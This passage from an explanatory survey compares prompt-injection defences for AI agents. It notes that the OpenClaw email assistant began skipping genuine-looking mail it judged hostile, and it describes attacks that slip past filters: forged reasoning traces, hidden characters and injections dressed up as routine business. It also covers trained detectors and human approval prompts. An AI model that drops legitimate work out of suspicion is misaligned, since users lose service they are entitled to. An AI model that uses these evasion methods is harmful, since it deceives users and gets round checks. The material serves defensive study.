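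To tell them apart, the researchers needed an attack that would work only if the model was wrong about where the text came from. Many current models write private reasoning before they answer, and training leads them to act on its conclusions. The researchers added passages that imitated this reasoning to user messages and web pages. A model that kept track of sources would treat such a passage as someone else's opinion.

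Forged reasoning made six OpenAI models from 2025 much more likely to comply with 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Plain requests and ordinary jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the rate rose above 80% for three of the models and to between 17% and 52% for the three in the GPT-5 family. The quality of the argument made little difference, as forgeries that justified the answer with something absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

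The researchers then had another model rewrite each forgery to remove the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of the target's reasoning. The argument stayed the same to a human reader, but average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewriting might have removed something besides style, but measurements from inside the models support the researchers' explanation. Before the rewriting, the forged passages registered as the model's own reasoning with an average probability of 79%, compared with 68% for its real reasoning. Afterward, the average for the forgeries fell to 29%.

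The fall from 61% to 10% comes from chat conversations in which the user was the attacker, so it doesn't measure how well rewriting would protect an email assistant. An ordinary indirect injection imitates a user, and users don't share one style that software could strip out. The study also includes a test closer to the email assistant, in which an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. Ordinary injections in the page succeeded 26% of the time against the smallest model and at most 2% of the time against each of the others, so nearly all the models would have appeared safe on a static test. When the page also contained forged reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

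Developers can add forged reasoning to the training examples, and Ye and colleagues accept that this works up to a point, since leading models now catch most of the older attacks. But they argue that the side effects get worse as this training continues. A model trained to distrust text that resembles its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning if it cannot tell where the text came from. A model trained to refuse suspicious uploads will refuse some that its user wants. Control then passes from the person giving the instructions to the model's judgement of what looks normal. In the case of the email assistant, that judgement will sometimes be wrong, because the user may have good reasons to send a budget to someone new.

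In a plain-language version of their paper, which Willison quotes, the researchers predict "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly. Their evidence is limited, because they took internal measurements from only four open models of moderate size and tested the attacks on models that are now at least a generation old. Willison also describes a 2026 paper on reasoning traces taken from the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which found that models were much more likely to follow instructions that had got into their reasoning. This suggests that closed models also give reasoning unusual authority, though it doesn't show that they identify reasoning by its style.

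### Injection rates in newer models

In results from 2026, training still gave models some protection against new attacks, which suggests that it teaches them more than how to recognise old ones. Most of these results come from system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about the testing of a new model.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

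Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, in which attackers tried to cause irreversible harm such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. They kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured its own models without the safeguards it adds in its products, so the low rates reflect the model itself rather than a detector or a second model.

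Other companies' models did worse. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best of them, Muse Spark, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested these models through their public services, which may have included extra protection. The attacks also came from a fixed list, chosen because they worked on many models, and no one revised them for Opus 5.

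Anthropic's other tests used attackers who had refined their methods by interacting with models. The table shows the results for models that reason before they act, without added safeguards. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Operating a computer: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Web browsing: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
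|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 7.14% (7) | 31.5% (81) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 2.25% (4) | 0.93% (9) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.82% (4) | 29.7% (71) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 3.70% (11) |

Opus 5 does much better than Opus 4.8 in every column. The improvement is hard to attribute to better prompt wording, and it shows that training can do much more than the results for StruQ and MetaSecAlign would suggest. But a very low success rate per attempt can still mean a much higher one per scenario. In the coding column, only about one attempt in 180 worked against Opus 5, yet the attacker eventually succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

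Resistance doesn't carry over reliably from one kind of work to another either. Mythos 5 was among the hardest models to attack in coding, but attackers succeeded in more than half of its browsing scenarios. This pattern is consistent with memorisation, since a model that reliably tracked the source of its text might do so on a web page as well as in a code file. The gap could also come from differences in how hard the attacks were.

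Anthropic says it deliberately made the conditions generous to the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection each time they try. But the coding test favoured the newer models in one way, because Anthropic reused an automated attacker that had learned on earlier models. An attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself would probably do better.

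OpenAI's figures are low too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing. This method is closer than a fixed list of attacks to the fresh attacks that worked for image classifiers. Indirect attacks, the kind that matter to an email assistant, succeeded far more often. When the instructions arrived in emails, web pages, files or tool responses, the average attack success rate was 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for two other versions, Terra and Luna.

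By OpenAI's measure, Luna is slightly more resistant than Terra and Sol. On the Gray Swan benchmark it is the least resistant, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. The two tests used different attacks and counted success differently, and neither is obviously the right one, so a buyer who relied on one system card could easily pick the wrong model.

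Comparisons over time have a similar problem. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a failure rate of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models had come close to a perfect score. The figures for Opus 5 come from different attacks and can't be compared directly with these, but both the near-perfect scores and the drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 point to rapid progress. Progress has continued since July. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included.

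### The OpenClaw email challenge

The best-known evidence in favour of telling the model to ignore injected instructions comes from a single programmer's experiment. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an email address to an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, and invited the public to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Irarrázaval wrote about fifteen lines of rules telling it never to reveal the file and never to let anything in an email lead it to run code, change its own files or send data elsewhere.

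*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes how the assistant received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days. People posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages. Google suspended the account for suspicious activity. By June, some 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts, and nobody had obtained the secret.

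The setting was realistic in some ways. The assistant was technically able to send mail, and according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), only a written instruction told it not to reply without its owner's approval. No permission check or outgoing filter would have stopped a successful injection from leaking the secret. There were many attackers, some of them inventive, and the prize eventually rose to $1,000.

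Willison (2026), who has long warned about prompt injection, was surprised that 6,000 attempts had failed and took it as a sign that the laboratories' training is making these attacks much harder. He still advised against using a model anywhere that a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. How much these failures prove is partly a statistical question, but the design of the challenge also limits what they can show.

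Attackers in the OpenClaw challenge got almost no feedback. The assistant checked its mail every few hours and didn't answer failed attempts, because replying to everyone would have cost too much. A sender saw only an entry in a public log. In Microsoft's email contest, by comparison, participants found out which stages each attempt had passed. Most of the OpenClaw emails were single attempts, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange twenty messages with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent twenty variations at once.

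The assistant also had plenty of warning that it was under attack. A commenter on Hacker News (2026), the programmers' forum where Irarrázaval had posted the address, noted that a devious request for the secrets file is easier to spot when twenty other requests for it surround it. Irarrázaval reported that after about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its stored notes that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks, it also began skipping messages it had labelled as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An ordinary mailbox might contain only one hostile message among hundreds of genuine ones, which would give an assistant less warning.

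The challenge also didn't measure whether the assistant remained useful, which the skipped messages call into question, since an assistant can keep any secret by ignoring its mail. The rules were also unusually easy to state, because they named one file that the assistant never had a legitimate reason to share. Nobody could write an equivalent rule for an assistant whose job includes forwarding budgets.

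Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show what kept the secret safe. Irarrázaval credits both the rules and the model, writing in one place that the fifteen lines were "enough" and in another that the choice of model was probably why nobody succeeded. Every attempt faced the same model with the same kind of rules, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The rules may have been the main reason, Opus 4.6 might have kept the secret without them, or the rules may work only with a model that Anthropic has already trained to prioritize such rules.

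Other tests of Opus 4.6 don't settle the matter. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card that an injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards, so the model can resist well on its own. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Reading email through OpenClaw could resemble either setting.

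A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Irarrázaval could send the stored emails to Opus 4.6 and to a weaker model, each with and without the rules, and has said that trying weaker models would be a good next step. Quarkslab's medical assistant, which ran on a much weaker model, broke its written rule. That suggests the rules need a strong model to work, although Quarkslab's assistant differed from Irarrázaval's in many other ways.

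## Filtering what goes in and what comes out

Warnings and training let hostile text reach the model and depend on the model to ignore it. Another common proposal is to put software around the model that blocks dangerous text. People call several versions of this "filtering". A list of forbidden phrases blocks any input that contains wording from past attacks. A trained detector, which vendors often sell as a "guardrail", is a separate classifier that looks for attacks. An output check is ordinary code that inspects the model's output, for instance for passwords, before anyone receives it.

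These filters are all easy to add and need no change to the model, which most developers rent from a company such as OpenAI or Google and can't retrain. A phrase list or an output check may take only a few lines of code, and developers can download several detectors for free. The filters also stop some careless attackers, such as those who copy a well-known injection from the internet. The email assistant's software could scan each message before the model reads it and hold back the suspicious ones, much as a spam filter does.

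### Lists of forbidden phrases

Many familiar injections use stock phrases telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Code can search for these phrases almost instantly, and a developer can see exactly why it blocked a message.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested prompt-shield, the author's own open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections that were not used to design it. Using only its handwritten patterns, the tool caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler indirect injections that lacked such wording. Developers have little reason to understate how well their own tools work, so the lower figure probably doesn't understate the tool's performance.

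David C advises developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases because an attacker can reword an attack in infinitely many ways. Synonyms, other languages and roundabout requests all work on a model that understands ordinary speech, so adding a phrase to the list after each attack still leaves infinitely many rewordings. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested a defence that combined a pattern list with a language model that screened for anything the patterns missed. The automated attacker learned from what the defence blocked and reached a near-complete leak of the protected secrets in 39 rounds, sooner than against any other defence in the study.

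Looser matching helps a little. Munirathinam adapted a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences, so that a synonym counts as a partial match with a known attack. This caught more reworded attacks, but the tool's false alarm rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless messages containing words common in attacks. The method caught 19 of 20 test attacks at first, but none after an attacker who knew its table of synonyms revised them.

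### Trained detectors

A detector can flag an attack without matching an exact phrase. Its developers train it on attacks and harmless text, and it gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. The software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors in 2025: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor, and the academic detector PIGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, their automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% of the time against PIGuard, and every time when there was no detector. The human contestants also produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors.

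PIGuard's better result came with so much blocking of harmless material that Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a detector. PromptGuard left that figure almost unchanged at 72%, but it did little to stop even AgentDojo's stock attack, which worked 26% of the time with PromptGuard and 30% without it. The detectors did slow the search for a successful attack. The median successful attack took 13 queries against Gemini alone and 46 with PIGuard in front.

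With GPT-5 Mini as the protected model, the search succeeded 49% of the time against PIGuard and 56% of the time against Model Armor. PromptGuard did not change the search's success rate.

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *PIArena* without giving the attacker the detectors' scores. Their attacker was a small language model that rewrote each injection according to whether the defence had blocked it or the protected model had ignored it. Averaged over 13 sets of tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time against PromptGuard and 79% against PIGuard. The protected model was also small, and the attacker succeeded 99% of the time when there was no defence, so a stronger model would probably have resisted more of the attacks that got past the detectors.

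Some attacks evade a detector without any rewording. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, chief executive of the security company Mindgard, describes tests in which text hidden inside emoji and unusual characters got past detectors nearly 100% of the time. A detector's software may discard or merge these characters before classifying the text, while the larger model can still read the hidden text. Developers can fix this by making the detector process text as the model does. More generally, Garraghan says, detectors are often small classifiers trained on far less varied text than the models they protect.

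### Injections that look like routine business

Many of the injections that got past the detectors were not obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user. They often presented the attacker's action as an administrative step or a company procedure, both of which are common in legitimate business messages.

Suppose a message asks the email assistant to send the quarterly forecast to a new accountant. The accountant may be real and the user may want the forecast sent, or the message may come from a thief. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a detector that receives only the wording can't tell them apart. If the developer lowered the threshold enough to flag the thief's message, the detector would also flag the honest one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot catch such injections without many more false alarms, particularly when they examine the text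 out of context.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* warns that software that sorts incoming text into attacks and ordinary input does not usually catch fully developed attacks. It compares recognizing these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One such attack, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process.

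Geng and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the attacker plants false information but no instructions, and the model uses that information to answer a user's question. These attacks succeeded 81% of the time both with PIGuard and with no defence. The planted text contains no command for a detector to find, and the user still gets the attacker's answer, even if one calls this disinformation rather than prompt injection.

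### False alarms

A detector with impressive scores can still be impractical if attacks are rare. For example, a company's email assistants might receive 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which carry an attack. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would catch 99 of the attacks but also flag 9,999 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

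Spending a minute on each alarm would take someone about four weeks of work. If the software dropped flagged messages without review, it would stop 99 attacks, but the company's staff would lose 9,999 legitimate emails. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attacks could do, but few people would keep such a filter on.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. This detector classifies 99% of messages correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% correctly. For half its alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless messages. These numbers are hypothetical, and the share of alarms that are real would be higher at a company that received more attacks. If 10,000 of the million messages carried attacks, half of the same detector's alarms would be real.

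False alarms interrupt legitimate work and make people trust the safeguard less. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore argues for measuring how many attacks a detector catches at a low false alarm rate.

Two real, free detectors performed much worse than the one in the example. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless text. A detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text. Among the example's million messages, ProtectAI v2 would catch 8 attacks and raise about 42,000 false alarms. Deepset's detector would catch nearly all the attacks but block more than 800,000 harmless messages.

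Harmless messages about security are a particular problem because they share vocabulary with attacks. An IT department's email explaining prompt injection to staff could easily set off a detector that has learned to associate certain words with attacks. The NotInject test collection consists of harmless messages built around such words. Its creators acknowledge that it may underestimate the problem in realistic text. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) instead takes harmless messages on topics close to security from public collections.

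### Detectors trained on what agents read

Agents mostly read records, lists and confirmations from their tools, which look very different from the prompts in many detector tests. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on this kind of text. For each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls without a language model or an attacker. Everything the tools returned was therefore harmless, and any alarm was a mistake.

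The false-alarm rates ranged from zero to more than 90%. PIGuard gave its highest possible danger score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. An agent usually reads several tool outputs during a task, and one false alarm can stop the whole task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of texts and its errors are independent, a task with ten texts has nearly a 10% chance of being stopped.

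Liu then planted known attacks in the outputs and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The table shows six of the detectors. BIPIA is an older test made up of emails, tables and programming questions.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped at the default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
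| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard looks excellent on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. Liu traced the difference to PIGuard's published training data, which contains 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. The BIPIA attacks in the table came from the same generator as those examples and appeared in the same kinds of document, though none of the attacks were in the training data.

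Training on an attack's wording didn't by itself help PIGuard catch it. PIGuard's training data included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those carrying other attacks. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both sets of agent tasks, had trained on none of the attacks, but it had trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. A detector seems to work best on text with the same form as its training examples, so a company choosing one should test it on what its own agent reads.

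The newest detectors are clearly better than those of 2023 and 2024, and several rarely flag harmless outputs, but the tests are too small to show that any detector could meet the standard of one false alarm in 10,000. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a detector that wrongly flagged one text in 200 would get the same result nearly a fifth of the time. On τ-bench, it flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million.

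Liu's tests were also static, so the detection rates are upper bounds. Prompt Guard 2, for example, caught 69.4% of the fixed AgentDojo attacks in Liu's test, but the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues beat it 94% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tests used different thresholds, so the figures are not directly comparable. Nobody has yet published an equally thorough adaptive attack on Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender.

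Nearly every detector also missed most injections that asked for a harmless, unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these on BIPIA, the next best caught 39%, and none of the others exceeded 20%. Liu recommends using a detector alongside restrictions on the system, not in place of them. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Removing the injection and keeping the rest

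Much of the harm from a false alarm comes from losing the whole message. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter that tries to delete only the injected part. If a supplier's email contains a delivery date and a planted command, the email assistant should receive the date without the command.

DataFilter is itself a language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Wang and colleagues took about 19,000 ordinary pairs of requests and documents, inserted simulated injections, and trained the model to reproduce each document without the injection. They also included untouched documents so it would learn to leave harmless text alone.

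Unlike most detectors, the filter receives the user's request along with the document. Wang and colleagues found this essential. An earlier version without the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it did so by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including legitimate ones. For example, the items in an emailed to-do list are instructions, and the user may have asked for them.

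Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced attack success from more than 40% to about 2% and reduced the protected model's performance by about 1%. It also stopped more than 99% of the injections that Wang and colleagues wrote specifically to fool it. But when they used the automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacks succeeded 83% of the time on AgentDojo. That was lower than the 93% to 99% for the other defences they compared, but they still list it as a limitation. Some successful injections used the same false requirement that beat prompt sandwiching. Such a requirement is hard to separate from the text that the filter is supposed to keep.

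Two other groups have since tested DataFilter, and both got weaker results. The table gives the averages from Geng and colleagues, who used a small open model and 13 sets of tasks.

| Measure | No defence | With DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with no attack | 74% | 63% |
| Success of a fixed attack combining several known tricks | 72% | 22% |
| Success of a plainly worded injection | 56% | 37% |
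| Success of the adaptive attack | 99% | 58% |

The loss averaged 11 percentage points but varied widely between tasks. DataFilter hardly affected short question-and-answer tasks, but performance fell from 100% to 34% when the model had to find a particular passage in a long document, and from 61% to 21% when it had to complete computer code. Wang and colleagues had tested mainly short instructions and agent tasks. Geng and colleagues also found that DataFilter worked fairly well on AgentDojo, where Wang and colleagues had reported their best results, reducing the success rate of the standard attack from 42% to 8%.

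*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested newer models with three injection templates, none of them tuned to DataFilter, and counted an attack as successful in a given case if any template worked. Attacks succeeded in 71% to 88% of cases without a defence and in 12.5% to 32.1% with DataFilter. The models scored 87% or 88% on their ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 96% to 99% without it.

Both groups have competing defences, so they had some interest in finding faults in DataFilter. But Geng and colleagues also reported that the adaptive attack beat their own filter, PISanitizer, 86% of the time. The tests suggest that DataFilter blocks a good share of injections, though far fewer than its original figures implied, and that developers need to check what it deletes from long documents.

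### Checking the output in ordinary code

The best result for any kind of filter comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study by researchers at the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan. They put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second AI system tried to extract the secrets by chatting with the chatbot, making ten attempts in each round and refining whatever had worked best. Both systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

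The study compared nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. One had no defence, and others used written security rules, markers around the user's text, a ranking of instructions, or rules repeated at both ends of the prompt. The output check was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions.

After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked reasonable, with only partial leaks. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds. Near-complete leaks occurred in round 49 with the written security rules, round 84 with the markers, round 247 with the ranked instructions and round 277 with the repeated rules. These leaks came suddenly, after long periods in which almost nothing had leaked, so a short test would have missed them.

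Only the configurations with an output check prevented all leaks. The researchers ran the check three times by itself and three times with all the other defences. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000 each, which would make 30,000. When they removed the output check from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, though none exposed a complete secret.

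This kind of check suits a known secret unusually well, because the developer can search for the exact string. It only has to recognise three strings, not the unlimited variety of attacks that an input filter faces. Like a permission check, it works whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to do. False alarms on the secret itself should be extremely rare, because a long random token has no reason to appear in a normal reply.

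The perfect score is less conclusive than it looks, however, because the check and the researchers' scoring system both searched for exact text. Both would have missed a secret that the model spelled out letter by letter, encoded or described indirectly. The attacker learned from the scoring system's results, so it had no incentive to look for encoded leaks. The researchers acknowledge that exact matching misses such leaks and suggest adding a language model to look for disguised secrets, but attackers might be able to fool that model too. Swept AI sells testing of this kind, and the study recommends its product.

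The researchers also recommend the simpler precaution of keeping secrets out of the model's input. If a separate program holds the database password and makes the connection, no injection can get the model to reveal it.

The study tested only whether a chatbot would reveal secrets to the person typing, and its result doesn't carry over to an agent that acts. The email assistant has no short list of strings that must never appear in its output, since its job is to quote and summarise private mail. In the Superhuman leak, the stolen text was the text the user had asked the assistant to summarise. A check that blocked every phrase from the mailbox would have stopped the leak, but it would also have blocked the summary.

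Some harmful actions, such as deleting a file, involve no secret. Ordinary code can reliably check some parts of a command, such as whether an email recipient's address is on an approved list. This check restricts where the assistant may send mail, and the code doesn't have to judge whether the message is an attack.

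## Asking a human to approve each action

Ordinary code can check whether a recipient is on an approved list, but unlike the user, it can't determine whether a message to somebody new is wanted. Many people therefore suggest that an agent stop before each consequential action, show the user what it is about to do, and continue only if the user agrees.

The user knows things a detector can't tell from a message's wording, such as whether the new accountant asking for the forecast is real. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, argue that better models won't remove this advantage. People give agents vague requests, and the facts that would settle an unclear case, such as how much risk the user will accept, may exist only in the user's head. Of the 21 agent products the paper examined, 15 ask for approval while they work.

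Approval also leaves the decision with someone who is accountable for it, and it comes before the action, which matters when a payment or deletion can't be undone. Ordinary code enforces the pause, so even if an injection has taken over the model, the action can't run until the user clicks to approve it. The protection then depends on the user making the right decision.

### What a reviewer needs

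To decide well, a person needs enough information about each request, time to read it, and few enough requests to give each one some attention. Approval prompts often give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt displayed a command without explaining its effect. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

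Even a clear approval request can omit information the user needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to know what the agent did several steps earlier to see the problem.

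Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve approval requests each. Half the requests were harmless and half broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
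| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half but doubled the time per decision. Only 20 people used each screen, and the difference between the last two screens could be chance. The volunteers also had nothing else to do. Someone who spent 33 seconds on each of a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them.

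### How people use approval prompts

Most evidence on everyday use comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

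A high approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, finds that users interrupted Claude Code or objected to its response about half the time. Developers evidently do supervise the work, though a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

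Many developers avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About 62% of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that more experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

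Developers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that constant requests defeat the point of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

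Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could lead people both to hear about more problems and to approve more actions. Warning staff about the risks may therefore do little to change how they respond to approval prompts.

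### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Surveys depend on people judging their own attention. Anthropic measured it directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also checked the same commands with auto mode, in which a classifier built on a language model decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

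Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. In this study, people answering every prompt added almost no protection beyond the classifier's.

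The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, although people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it benefits when customers let its agents run for longer, and it published the study in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The vendor recorded the decisions, which offers some protection against bias. But the article gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also omits how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, though the classifier didn't do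 that, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's staff.

The test conditions could have biased the result in either direction. People who know they are being assessed may take more care than usual, which would make 13.6% too high. But the testers had none of their own files at risk and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do any harm, so developers working on their own code have more reason to refuse. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work, but even if the true rate were several times higher, they would still approve many of them.

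The study also used clearly dangerous commands, but an attacker can try to make an injected action look like part of the user's task, which would probably make it harder to catch. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the harmful ones.

### Other experiments and older research on warnings

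People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

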